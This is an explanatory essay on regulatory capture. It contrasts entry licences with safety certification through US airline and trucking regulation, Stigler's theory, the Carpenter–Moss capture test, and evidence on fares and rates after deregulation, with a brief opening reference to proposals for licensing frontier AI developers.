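# Entry licensing and safety certification as different risks of regulatory capture

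## Two kinds of government permission and what capture means

Many businesses need a government agency's permission to open, expand or sell a product. An entry licence is permission to be in a business at all, and the state may refuse it because it thinks the market has enough suppliers. Safety certification is a finding that a product or activity meets a safety standard, and in principle anyone who meets the standard can have it. Both keep some firms out of a market, and both give firms a reason to try to influence the agency that decides. Scholars use the term regulatory capture for cases where an industry succeeds in steering regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. The distinction between licensing and certification has become topical because of proposals since 2023 to make developers of frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of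 their time) obtain government permission. Much of the argument over those proposals is about whether a licence would protect the public or the companies already in the lead.

### Aviation had both

American aviation illustrates the difference because the industry has been subject to both kinds of permission. The *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) gave a new body, the Civil Aeronautics Authority, power over routes, fares and safety. Title IV of the Act covered the economics of airlines and Title VI covered safety. *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)*, an encyclopedia entry, traces how the Authority later became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* then split economic and safety regulation between two agencies. The CAB kept economic control, while safety went to a new Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had its own declaration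 of policy.

Under the 1938 Act, an airline that wanted to fly a new route needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity, the legal form that entry licences took for airlines and truckers. The Authority posted notice of the airline's application and held a public hearing. Before the hearing, any interested person, which could include an airline already on the route, could file a protest. The applicant had to satisfy the Authority that it was "fit, willing, and able" to fly the route properly and that the public convenience and necessity required the service. An airline could make itself fitter by hiring better pilots or raising more capital, but whether the service was required depended largely on facts outside its control, such as how well other carriers already served the same cities. Congress told the Authority to count competition as being in the public interest only "to the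 extent necessary to assure the sound development" of the air system.

An airline already in business could get a certificate without showing that anyone needed its service. It only had to prove that it had flown continuously from May 14, 1938 until the licensing section took effect. The Authority then had to certify its existing routes unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient.

The certificate named the cities the airline could serve. The airline had to file its fares publicly, charge exactly those fares, and ordinarily give thirty days' notice of any change. It also needed consent to abandon a route or transfer the certificate. But Congress barred the Authority from restricting an airline's right to add flights or change its aircraft on a route it already held.

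A type certificate is the government's approval of an aircraft design. Under the general safety section of the U.S. Code (2011), the FAA must first set minimum standards for design, materials, construction and performance. When a manufacturer applies for a certificate, the FAA investigates under the section on type certificates in the U.S. Code (2019) and "shall issue" the certificate if it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the standards. The original 1958 wording, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, referred to proper design and construction "for safe operation". The finding does not depend on whether airlines want another model or whether an existing manufacturer would lose sales to it.

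Both provisions contain the words "shall issue", but they differ in how much control the applicant has over the result. An aircraft designer can read the standard, build to it and expect a certificate, whereas an airline in 1939 could do everything well and still be refused because the Authority thought the route had enough service.

### Stigler's argument

The best-known account of why industries want such controls is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and then have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. He was opposing the habit of treating regulation as a public-spirited, if sometimes unsuccessful, attempt to correct market failures. The phrase "regulatory capture" has since become associated with him, although he never used it, as Carrigan and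 Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

Stigler started from the state's lawful power to coerce, which no private firm has. The state can tax people and forbid them to trade. An industry that could direct this power could use it in four ways: to obtain a cash subsidy, to control the entry of rivals, to hinder substitute products (or help complementary ones), and to fix prices.

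Industries often ask government for control over entry instead of cash, because new firms would enter to collect the cash and the existing ones would have to share it. Control over entry keeps the benefit with the incumbents, the firms already in the market. Economists call such a benefit a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay. Stigler's example was the system of quotas that then limited oil imports. He estimated that it cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, and that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well if it had not had to share the money with new refiners. He allowed an exception for industries whose supply responds little to price, which have less to fear from newcomers and may prefer cash.

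Entry control may still not be enough. A licensed trucking firm can put more trucks on the road under the same licence, and if all the licensed firms do so, they will compete the rent away. Stigler concluded that such industries need price control as well. His reasoning fits the 1938 Act, which controlled both entry and fares but left airlines holding a certificate free to add flights.

Stigler also had to explain why elected politicians would supply regulation that most voters would reject if asked directly. His answer is that such a rule takes a small sum from each consumer and gives a large one to a few firms. Consumers would spend more on learning about the rule and organising against it than they would save by defeating it. The firms know what the rule is worth to them, and can offer a political party votes, campaign money and jobs. If a legislator refuses ten industries, all ten will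 back an opponent, while most of the people spared the cost will never hear of it.

Stigler did not think industries got everything they asked for. Hearings and delays cost money, outsiders get involved, and small firms tend to get more than their market share would warrant. For example, the smallest oil refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

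Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his argument. He compared state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s and found stricter limits where railway hauls were short and trucks therefore threatened railways most. Haul length, the number of farm trucks and road quality together accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But short hauls are also common where population is dense, and Carrigan and Coglianese report the objection that a state might sensibly keep heavy trucks off crowded roads whatever the railways wanted. Stigler's second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and architects, gave results that he described as not robust.

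### What it takes to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has raised two objections to Stigler that matter for comparing entry licences with safety rules. He argued in ProMarket (2021) that Stigler had a theory of incumbent protection, and that many regulations do not fit it. Environmental rules fit poorly, and so does the approval of new medicines, where the established firms that stood to gain fought the laws hard. The second objection is that Stigler's cases were mostly economic regulation of particular industries, which is not enough to support a claim about all regulation. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist much more sympathetic to Stigler, concedes part of the point in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, edited by Lancieri and Zingales. He says industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation and then play a prominent role in running it.

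Carpenter also objected to Stigler's view that one should deduce the purpose of a law from who gains by it. He replied that even a neutral regulator can end up favouring large, old firms simply because it has more data on them and is therefore less uncertain about their products. Benefit to incumbents is thus a reason to look for capture, but not enough to prove it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accordingly put intent into the definition. For them, capture occurs when an industry, deliberately and by its own efforts, repeatedly turns the rules that govern it, or the way officials apply those rules, from the public's benefit to its own. Anyone alleging it should do three things:

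- state a view of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted deliberately to bring the move about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This is a demanding test. Writers on capture often cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator. Olney expected the commission to come round to the railways' view and thought it could be useful to them. The letter sounds damning, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and is not direct evidence of what the commission did. They think the CAB's control of airline entry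 comes closer than any other American case to passing all three parts of the test, but even there they call proof that the industry caused the shift "elusive".

The first part of the test is hard to apply. In another piece for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed. But in the 1938 Act, Congress told the regulator to limit competition, so an official who turned away a new airline might have been following the law. Any capture would then have to have occurred in the making of the statute, unless the public interest is measured by something other than what Congress enacted, such as the welfare of passengers.

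Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two directions of capture. In Stigler's version, an industry obtains or keeps rules that shut rivals out. In what they call corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, which saves them the cost of complying. Corrosive capture need not exclude anyone, and the whole industry can want it at once. In aviation, an established airline would want the CAB to judge need strictly, at least for other applicants. A manufacturer has reason to want the FAA to judge its own design leniently. The 1958 Act allowed private persons to make findings on the agency's behalf, and this provision later became central to the dispute over Boeing's 737 MAX.

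The remedies differ too. If an entry licence only protects incumbents, abolishing it may well leave the public better off. Abolishing a safety rule because firms have weakened it would give those firms the rest of what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong only when the public would be better served by no regulation, or by replacing the rule and agency altogether. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces regulation's benefit to the public, but the public still gains on balance. They suspect some weak capture is fairly common.

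### Five questions for sorting a permission

Governments use "licence", "certificate" and "approval" almost interchangeably, so a permission's official title is a poor guide to which kind it is. What an applicant must show and what the permission then controls are more useful guides. The table applies five questions to the two aviation permissions.

| Question | Airline route certificate (1938) | Aircraft type certificate |
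|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need or safety? | Need, together with fitness to provide the service | Safety of the design |
| May rivals object that they would lose business? | Yes, by protest and at a public hearing | Lost business is no ground for refusal |
| Are numbers, prices, territory or output fixed? | Cities named and fares controlled; number of flights left free | No |
| Does the permission attach to a firm, a product or an activity? | A firm, for a named route | A product |
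| Is the standard published, so that whoever meets it is entitled to permission? | No standard of need that an applicant could meet in advance | Yes |

The 1938 Act could require the Authority to reject a new service partly because it would hurt a competitor. One clause covered airlines that held mail contracts and asked to serve certain additional cities. The Authority had to refuse if two conditions were met: a competitor already serving the city under its own contract proved that it would suffer, and the Authority found that the public did not require the extra service.

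Real permissions will often give mixed answers. The requirement that an airline be fit, willing and able was part of an entry licence, though on its own it resembles a safety or competence check. Title VI included an operating certificate for air carriers, which is a safety permission held by a firm. The fourth question is therefore the weakest of the five for sorting permissions, and a permission held by a company is not necessarily an entry licence. The first three deserve more weight because they show whether an agency has the legal means to protect incumbents from competition. They do not show whether the agency has used those means for the industry's benefit, which requires the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for.

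The fifth question matters even when an agency sincerely cares about safety and has no authority to consider need, hear rivals or set prices. Without a published standard, a refused applicant cannot show that it qualified, and outsiders cannot easily tell a safety judgment from a favour to a competitor.

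## How airline and trucking licences kept competitors out

In April 1953 a group trading as North American Airlines asked the Civil Aeronautics Board for permission to fly cheap coach services between San Francisco, Los Angeles, Denver, Chicago and New York. The group already ran three "irregular" airlines, which the Board allowed to operate without the route certificates that established airlines held. Irregular carriers had shown that low fares had a market. In 1950 two others, American Air Transport and Miami Airlines, together flew 1,247 trips at fares close to those for a railroad coach seat, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Civil Aeronautics Bd. v. Am. Air Transp., Inc* (1952). To get certificates for regular routes, North American had to prove public need.

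### North American's application

The Board never considered the transcontinental route as a whole. It dealt with new routes in large regional cases, each covering many airlines' proposals, and it divided North American's application among three of these cases. The part east of Chicago went into the New York–Chicago Service Case, and the part between California and Chicago went into the Denver Service Case, which included an application that Trans World Airlines (TWA) had filed in 1945.

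In 1954 North American asked the Board to consider its eastern routes in the Denver case as well. It argued that other applicants could combine a new route awarded in that case with routes they already held to offer nonstop flights to the East, and that it was entitled to compete for that traffic in the same hearing. The Board refused because the request was late and would have made the case much larger. In *North American Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1957), one of its two rulings on the application, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court found nothing arbitrary in the refusal.

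The Board had a legal reason for hearing rival applications together. In a case about radio licences, the Supreme Court had held that an agency that could grant only one of two applications must hear both before choosing. Courts then extended the rule to airline applications that excluded each other "as a matter of economic fact", as the Second Circuit's *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1959) recounts. Two radio stations on one frequency physically interfere with each other, but two airlines can fly the same route, so their applications conflicted only if the route had too little traffic for both, which was largely for the Board to judge. In one contest between applicants in the 1940s, the Board certified Piedmont Aviation and turned down State Airlines, which challenged the choice in the D.C. Circuit's *State Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1949).

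Incumbents could oppose a newcomer before the Board and then again in court. American, Capital, Northwest, TWA and United all intervened in the litigation over North American's routes east of Chicago, and the reasoning that decided the case was about the revenue of airlines like them. The hearing examiner, who took evidence and recommended a decision, cited an earlier case in which the Board had conceded that low coach fares would create a new market. But the Board had regarded the new passengers as potential revenue that existing airlines could use to extend cheap fares to their "lean routes" and to cities with less traffic, and too many carriers would dilute that revenue.

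The examiner found that the existing airlines had since expanded their coach services substantially. He also thought that future traffic would not justify adding an airline serving only selected large cities. The Board agreed, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision in *North American Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1956) because the record supported it. Under this reasoning, a low-fare applicant that proved cheap tickets would attract new passengers also identified revenue that the Board could reserve for the incumbents.

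Supporters of licensing assumed that protected airlines would use their revenue to serve less profitable places, but the certificates gave the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) little power to make them do so. In *Airline Deregulation*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Ascik (1978) writes that a certified airline had to provide only minimal service and could drop cities fairly easily. Ascik also cites CAB figures for 1976 showing that 124 of the top 500 nonstop markets for which airlines held certificates had no service.

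In the Denver case the Board awarded routes to Continental and Western, largely to strengthen them. Another reason it gave for refusing North American was that the law required an applicant to be "willing" to obey the Act, and the group's four central figures had a long association with flagrant violations. North American replied that the Board should have weighed the other applicants' violations too. The judges did not resolve this dispute in either case because they considered the findings on public need sufficient, and an applicant with a clean record could have lost on those findings too.

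### Forty years without a new trunk airline

Sixteen airlines kept the major interstate routes they were flying in 1938 and became known as the trunk airlines. After mergers, eleven of them remained in 1974. *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 study by the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, reports that travel on airlines regulated by the Civil Aeronautics Board grew about 230-fold over roughly the same period. The trunk airlines still accounted for 88 percent of domestic passenger-miles on certified carriers in 1974.

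The Board gave no new domestic airline a trunk certificate in all that time. Ascik reports that 79 airlines had applied for one since 1950, often offering lower fares. Accounts of the period usually give the same figure, but Ascik cites no source for it. He also does not separate the applications that the Board refused after a hearing from those that it dismissed or left undecided.

An applicant could wait years without a ruling on whether the public needed its service. By the time *Delta Air Lines Inc v. Civil Aeronautics Board* reached court, the Board had been considering for nearly ten years which airline should compete with National Airlines on nonstop flights between Miami and Los Angeles, and National still had the route to itself.

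World Airways, a charter carrier, applied in April 1975 to fly from Newark and Baltimore to Oakland and Ontario, California, for $89 one way. It planned to use airports away from the main hubs and to keep its aircraft full. Nine months later the Civil Aeronautics Board dismissed the application without considering its merits, ruling that a 1962 law barred charter carriers from also holding scheduled routes. Eight established airlines intervened in the court case that followed. In *World Airways, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1976), the D.C. Circuit found no such prohibition in the law and sent the application back for the Board to consider, twenty months after World had filed it.

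### What passengers paid

Some airlines avoided the Board by staying inside one state. Pacific Southwest Airlines and Air California flew only within California, and Southwest Airlines only within Texas. State regulators still oversaw them, but were sometimes less restrictive than the Board. FEE's *The Effects of Airline Regulation* (1984) quotes Lewis Engman, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that when Pacific Southwest began flying between Los Angeles and San Francisco, it charged less than half of what TWA, Western and United were charging. The Board then had to let the certified airlines lower their fares. The trip of about 340 miles came to cost half as much as the trip of about 215 miles from New York to Washington.

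Opponents of deregulation reasonably replied, as Ascik records, that a national airline might not be able to match intrastate airlines' fares even without regulation. Most intrastate flights were on busy routes, the airlines had no duty to keep serving smaller markets, and their crews seldom had to stay away overnight.

In 1972 Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, estimated what it would cost the trunk airlines to fly in a less regulated market. He began with their actual costs for 1967–69 and adjusted them for efficiencies that Pacific Southwest and other airlines had already achieved. He assumed all-coach cabins with closely spaced seats, 60 percent of them occupied, and a 12 percent return on capital before tax. He found that published fares on 30 busy routes were 20 to 95 percent higher than the fares needed to cover these costs.

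GAO reproduced Keeler's results and then revised his method. It replaced parts of his cost model with the Board's own, allowed for discount fares, and included first-class cabins and meal galleys on the aircraft that needed them. It also used 48 routes to represent the national system, instead of 30 busy ones. GAO estimated that fares were 52 percent too high in 1969 and 22 percent too high in 1974, after the Board had begun setting them by stricter standards. It estimated that passengers could have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year, and thought this conservative because the Board's cost model overstated the cost of short flights.

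The result depended heavily on how many seats each aircraft had and how many the airline filled. GAO changed these assumptions one at a time and got the following results for 1969–74.

| Assumption | Actual fares above estimated fares | Passengers' annual saving |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate: denser seating, 60% of seats filled | 22–52% | $1.4–1.8 billion |
| Share of seats filled as on the trunk airlines (52–59%) | 19–39% | $1.1–1.5 billion |
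| Share of seats filled as on Pacific Southwest in 1960–65 (72%) | 39–72% | $1.9–2.4 billion |
| Number of seats as on the trunk airlines | 6–39% | $0.5–1.5 billion |
| Manufacturers' maximum number of seats | 31–61% | $1.7–2.1 billion |

Actual fares were higher than GAO's estimates in every case, but the gap fell as low as 6 percent when GAO assumed the trunk airlines' roomier cabins. Assuming their emptier flights as well would have narrowed it further. Much of the extra fare therefore paid for more space and a better chance of getting a seat on a preferred flight. Some passengers probably valued both, but in California and Texas, where travellers could choose, many accepted a more crowded aircraft for a lower fare.

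GAO only partly answered the objection about smaller markets. It assumed that airlines could leave any route they wished, and it did not claim to know all the effects if Congress changed or abolished the system. It was more definite about safety. The FAA certified aircraft and pilots whether or not the CAB regulated the airline, and the airlines' trade association and the Department of Transportation agreed that safety was no argument for or against economic regulation.

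### Truckers had to prove that their rivals could not do the job

Congress had introduced the same kind of licence for interstate trucking in the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. A common carrier, which served the general public, needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity from the Interstate Commerce Commission. A contract carrier, which worked for particular customers, needed a permit. Companies needed no licence to carry farm products or their own goods.

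Congress meant existing truckers to keep their businesses, but the Commission made them prove their past service in detail. Nelson (1965), in *The Effects of Entry Control in Surface Transport*, explains that a trucker had to show that every part of the operation was genuine and had continued from the qualifying date until the Commission ruled. For most claims, the ruling came in 1941 or later. A firm that had since stopped carrying a product, or had carried it only occasionally, could lose the right to carry it.

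Moore reports in *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation* (1991) that the Commission received some 89,000 claims based on prior service and granted fewer than a third, many with considerable restrictions. Nelson puts the number of existing carriers at about 40,000, so many of them must have filed more than one claim, and the rejections do not mean that two-thirds of the industry lost its livelihood.

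The Interstate Commerce Commission generally refused to license a new trucking service unless the applicant could show that existing carriers were physically unable to handle the traffic. Existing carriers could protest, and the Commission sometimes accepted their claim, without evidence, that service was already adequate. It rarely investigated how efficient they were. It had decided early on that an applicant's offer of lower rates was irrelevant to whether existing service was adequate. Even if nobody was providing the proposed service, a certified carrier could defeat the application by saying that it would like to provide it. The Commission seldom refused applicants for failing the separate requirement that they be fit, willing and able.

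The law did not require the Commission to be so strict. In 1940 Congress set substantially the same requirements for water carriers, and the Commission applied them far more generously. Nelson suspects the Commission had realised by then that it had been too strict with trucks, though he also notes that fewer water carriers were competing and that the economy was growing. The law was different for freight forwarders, which arrange transport by other carriers. Until 1957 it barred the Commission from refusing a forwarder's permit solely because the new firm would compete with existing ones, and most applicants received one.

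Truckers who did get a certificate often found it very narrow. In 1941 the Board of Investigation and Research, a federal body, sampled 10 percent of regulated intercity truckers and found that 62 percent of them could carry only specified goods. Of these restricted truckers, excluding those with specialised equipment, about 40 percent could carry only one commodity or class of commodity. About a third of the whole sample faced restrictions on return loads, and almost a tenth were not allowed to carry anything on the way back.

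Buying a second certificate did not necessarily let a trucker take the direct route. The direct road from Cleveland to Pittsburgh was much shorter than the route through Buffalo, but a trucker with rights from Cleveland to Buffalo who bought rights from Buffalo to Pittsburgh still had to go through Buffalo, as Moore explains in an overview for Econlib, an online economics library.

### Rate bureaus and the price of a certificate

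Regulation covered truckers' prices as well as entry, as one would expect from Stigler's argument. Truckers had to file new rates thirty days in advance, and competitors could inspect them. If a competitor protested, the Commission normally suspended the rate while it investigated, and it rejected rates below its own estimate of the full cost.

Competing truckers also agreed on what to charge through organisations called rate bureaus. Antitrust law would normally forbid this, but Congress exempted the bureaus in 1948 by passing the Reed-Bulwinkle Act over President Truman's veto. A member could still file a lower rate on its own, but its bureau could protest against the filing until the Commission stopped this practice in 1975.

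The best evidence of what trucking regulation cost shippers comes from goods that became exempt from it. In the 1950s the Supreme Court held that dressed poultry and frozen fruit and vegetables were agricultural products and therefore exempt from the Commission's control. According to Moore, the Department of Agriculture found that trucking rates then fell by a third for fresh poultry, 36 percent for frozen poultry and 19 percent for frozen fruit and vegetables. Shippers also preferred the unregulated service. These figures are more persuasive than comparisons between different goods because they follow the same goods before and after the change. One comparison between different goods came from the National Broiler Council, whose members were shippers who stood to gain from lower rates. It told Congress in 1972 that shipping cooked poultry, which the Commission still regulated, cost nearly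 50 percent more than shipping fresh poultry.

Certificates became valuable for the operating rights they carried. *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* (Kafoglis, 1977) cites a trade association report that buyers paid about 15 to 20 percent of the annual revenue the rights produced. Associated Transport valued its rights at $976,000 in its accounts and sold them at auction in 1976 for $20.6 million. The Commission released data on 43 sales of operating rights alone between 1967 and 1971. The sellers received a total of $3,844,100 for rights they had bought for $776,800 and held for an average of about ten years.

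Kafoglis, then an economist at the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability, gives an example of how such prices arise. Suppose a trucker would be satisfied with a 10 percent return on $80,000 of equipment, but regulated rates yield 12 percent. The extra 2 percent is worth $1,600 a year, and an investor who wants a 10 percent return would pay up to $16,000 for the right to that income ($1,600 ÷ 0.10). A buyer who pays that much earns only an ordinary 10 percent on the total investment of $96,000, although shippers still pay the higher rates. A later owner of a certificate could thus complain truthfully of ordinary profits, because the previous owner had taken the gain.

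The Commission denied that it was restricting supply. It said it approved more than 80 percent of applications, and it issued over 4,000 operating rights a year. Kafoglis replied that most of these were narrow, such as permission to serve one new factory, or were extensions that no other trucker had opposed. Lawyers probably advised many clients against applying when the client would have to take business from an existing carrier. A high approval rate is weak evidence of open entry if the firms most likely to compete don't apply.

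However, the price of a certificate is an imperfect measure of monopoly profit. Truckers also bought rights in order to fix routes that the Commission's restrictions had made inefficient, so part of the price reflected savings from using less fuel and making fewer empty trips. The 43 sales were also a small sample, and they exclude rights that nobody bought.

Drivers appear to have shared in the gain. Before deregulation, licensed truckers paid unionised workers about 50 percent more than comparable workers earned in other industries, according to Moore. Around 60 percent of the industry's workers belonged to a union. The Teamsters, the drivers' union, might have won part of that premium in an open market, but new non-union firms would have made it harder to keep. The union strongly opposed deregulation.

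### Was this capture?

The airline and trucking regulators both protected incumbents. It is harder to show that they did so because the industries had captured them, since Carpenter and Moss require evidence that an industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest.

The airlines made surprisingly little money from their protection. Ascik puts their profit margins at 3 to 4 percent and says their return on investment was the lowest of the thirty largest American industries. In 1974 the trunk airlines had their best year since 1967 and earned about $324 million, according to AIA, the aerospace manufacturers' trade association. In 1975 the major airlines lost about $100 million, partly because of recession and fuel costs. Over the long run, the form of regulation also kept profits low. The Board kept fares above cost but could not restrict flights, so airlines competed for passengers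 by flying more often with emptier aircraft, which used up much of the profit. In the early 1970s some airlines agreed to cut flights on certain routes to stop this competition.

These low profits are evidence against the claim that the Board secured large and lasting gains for the airlines. They are weaker evidence that the Board was impartial, because passengers still paid the higher fares and newcomers still could not enter. Firms in an industry can ask for protection and then compete away most of what they gain from it. Trucking companies kept more of their gain. Kafoglis cites a *Business Week* survey in which they earned 20.9 percent on equity in the year to September 1976, compared with 13.7 percent for industry as a whole.

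The Board was also more willing to admit smaller airlines than the trunk record suggests. Ascik counts 86 new airlines since 1938, and GAO lists eight local service airlines operating in 1974. The Board's treatment of the irregular carriers is particularly hard to explain as capture. In the 1950s it tried to let them fly unlimited charters and sell individual tickets on up to ten flights a month on any route. The D.C. Circuit rejected the plan in 1956 after American Airlines challenged it. United challenged a second version, and the same court ruled against that version in 1960, but the Supreme Court later vacated the ruling.

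Congress gave charter carriers a secure legal basis in 1962. The Senate also wanted to let the Board grant them some permanent scheduled service, but the House committee removed the provision and the final Act left it out. American and other airlines sued the Board again over charter flights in the D.C. Circuit's *American Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1966). In these disputes the Board favoured more competition and the established airlines used the courts to resist it. Their clear effort to limit competition helps to satisfy the last part of the Carpenter and Moss test. But they won in 1956 because judges enforced the statute against the Board, so that victory is poor evidence that they controlled it.

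The first pressure to regulate trucking came from outside the industry. Railroads, which were losing profitable traffic to trucks, lobbied for federal control together with state regulators and the Interstate Commerce Commission. Moore writes that truckers opposed regulation until the mid-1930s. They changed their minds after the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, which had let them adopt rules restricting competition among themselves. Kafoglis adds that large shippers also supported regulation, as did large trucking firms, which were worried about their established markets.

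This history is consistent with Stigler's point that an industry may use the state to hinder a substitute. It does not support the claim that truckers obtained a regulator and controlled it from the start. The railroads did not get everything they might have wanted, since the Commission held that good rail service was no reason to refuse a trucker a licence. The Commission itself believed that firms with a duty to serve everyone needed protection from competitors who took only the best traffic. An agency that believes this can favour incumbents for decades without anyone having to persuade it.

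Many legislators thought they were preventing real harm. Trucking was easy to enter during the Depression, and rates fell as desperate operators competed for loads. Congress heard that these operators were neglecting maintenance and driving longer hours. If its members sincerely believed that unrestricted competition would ruin the industry and endanger the public, they did not pass the 1935 Act simply as a favour to the carriers, even if their economic reasoning was mistaken. Similar fears probably influenced the 1938 Act for airlines.

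But this explanation becomes weaker over time. Fear of a price war in the 1930s cannot explain why the Board still found no room for a new trunk airline after traffic had grown more than two-hundredfold. The Commission also didn't need to ignore an applicant's offer of lower rates to keep trucks safe. Nelson pointed out that the government could set standards for safety and financial responsibility directly, without limiting the number of firms.

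For most of this period, neither agency seriously questioned whether its original purpose still justified keeping competitors out. But by 1977 the Board had concluded that economic regulation of airlines no longer served the public interest, and it told GAO that Congress should make the fundamental change. A regulator that the industry completely controlled would have had little reason to ask for that.

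## What happened when entry control ended and safety rules stayed

Congress ended most economic control of airlines in 1978 and loosened it for trucking in 1980, while the safety rules for both industries stayed in force. These changes test whether a government can drop entry licensing and keep safety certification. If entry licences had mainly protected incumbents, prices should have fallen once newcomers could compete. If the licences had also kept unsafe operators out, accidents should have become more common. The test is imperfect because a recession, large swings in fuel prices and several new safety rules came in the same years.

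The truckers who held licences fought to keep them. Sam Peltzman, who worked on transport reform in the Nixon White House, recalls in ProMarket that truckers and the Teamsters lobbied hard against it. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, killed the plan because most members had truckers and Teamsters in their districts. He revived it as president in 1975, when rising inflation had made falling prices politically valuable. The episode is good evidence that the industry deliberately influenced policy to defend the licences, but it does not explain how they originated.

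### What Congress repealed and what it kept

The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* still required an airline to be fit, willing and able, but it weakened the test of need. A new domestic service now had to be only "consistent with" the public convenience and necessity, not "required by" it as before. In FindLaw's *What Prompted Airline Deregulation 20 Years Ago* (1998), a former Transportation Department official recalls that the old wording had let the Civil Aeronautics Board treat harm to an existing airline as a reason for refusal.

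Congress also set deadlines to limit the Board's delays. Within 90 days of an application, the Board had to dismiss it, schedule a hearing or begin a simplified procedure. If the Board then took more than 90 days to review an initial decision on a domestic route, that decision became final. According to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*, an airline could also add one route a year without review, and could protect one of its own routes from other airlines entering the same way.

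The need test for domestic passenger flights expired at the end of 1981, fare control ended at the start of 1983, and the Board closed at the start of 1985. A need test still applies to international routes, but under the current U.S. Code an opponent has to prove that the proposed service fails it.

The FAA went on certifying aircraft designs and airlines' operations as before. Congress declared that it intended "no diminution" in the standard of air safety and ordered the Secretary of Transportation to report every year on how deregulation was affecting safety.

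The Department of Transportation took over the check on an airline's fitness. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Judgment* (2009), the Department asks whether the airline has the managers and technical skill to run the service, has enough money, and is disposed to obey the law. It must withdraw the certificate of an airline that no longer passes. It also monitors the finances and operations of airlines already flying.

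The Department does not consider rivals' lost revenue in this fitness check, so the check works much more like safety certification than like the old route licence. It can still be slow. In its *Final Order* (2025), the Department found SkyWest Charter fit to fly as a commuter airline, in a docket that dated from 2022. The Department also requires every applicant to be a U.S. citizen, which keeps out foreign-owned airlines however safe or well financed they are.

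The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 went less far. According to Econlib, it made certificates much easier to get and required the ICC to lift most of its restrictions on goods, routes and territories. Truckers still needed a certificate and still had to file their rates. Trucking was deregulated gradually, as the ICC had already begun to relax its policy in the mid-1970s and some federal economic controls lasted until the mid-1990s.

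### New firms, lower prices and worthless certificates

By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined the 23 authorized to fly jets under regulation. Most of the new airlines soon failed or were bought by competitors. In trucking, the number of general freight carriers rose from 18,045 in 1980 to 30,481 at the end of 1984, according to government figures in the Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation*.

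After inflation, the average domestic air fare per mile fell by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after 1978, compared with 2.1 percent a year in the decade before. The decline alone is therefore weak evidence that deregulation lowered fares. Measuring the effect of deregulation requires an estimate of what fares would have been without it.

The best-known estimates come from *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation* (1986), by the economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston. They estimated that travellers gained about $6 billion a year from lower fares and better service, and that airlines gained $2.5 billion a year. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, they later estimated that fares were 22 percent lower than they would have been under continued regulation.

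Such estimates often compare actual fares with the standard industry fare level, a formula in the 1978 Act. The formula takes the fares of July 1, 1977 and adjusts them for changes in the airlines' operating cost per seat-mile (one seat, occupied or empty, flown one mile). In 2011 actual fares were about 26 percent below the formula level, which implies that passengers saved roughly $31 billion that year.

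But the formula assumes that airlines fill 55 percent of their seats, and in 2011 they filled 83 percent. If 80 percent of an airline's costs don't depend on the number of passengers, spreading those costs over the additional passengers would lower the formula fare by 27 percent and eliminate the whole saving. The estimate therefore depends on whether flights would have become as full under regulation. They probably would not have, given how empty the regulated airlines' flights had been. In that case, much of the saving came from deregulation, though passengers had to accept more crowded flights in return for part of it.

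Discounts also complicate the estimate, because average coach fares were already about 15 percent below the formula in 1977, when the CAB had started to relax its control. Deregulation fairly clearly lowered fares, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

Econlib reports that inflation-adjusted rates for full truckloads fell about 25 percent between 1977 and 1982, but demand was also falling. Mabley and Strack (1982), who had both worked in the ICC's policy office, note in *Deregulation* that intercity truck tonnage was 34 percent below its 1979 peak. They looked for evidence that a recession could not explain.

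Some of the evidence came from Florida, which abolished all its controls on entry and rates within the state on July 1, 1980, but kept its safety rules. The ICC compared 72 rates from Tampa to eight other Florida destinations in March 1980 and March 1981. Just over half had fallen, and most of the others had risen by only 2.5 percent, less than inflation. For the largest shipments in the most expensive class of goods, five of the eight rates had fallen by more than half. Economists had argued that carriers overcharged for these goods when they set rates collectively, and there is no obvious reason why a recession would have lowered these rates in particular.

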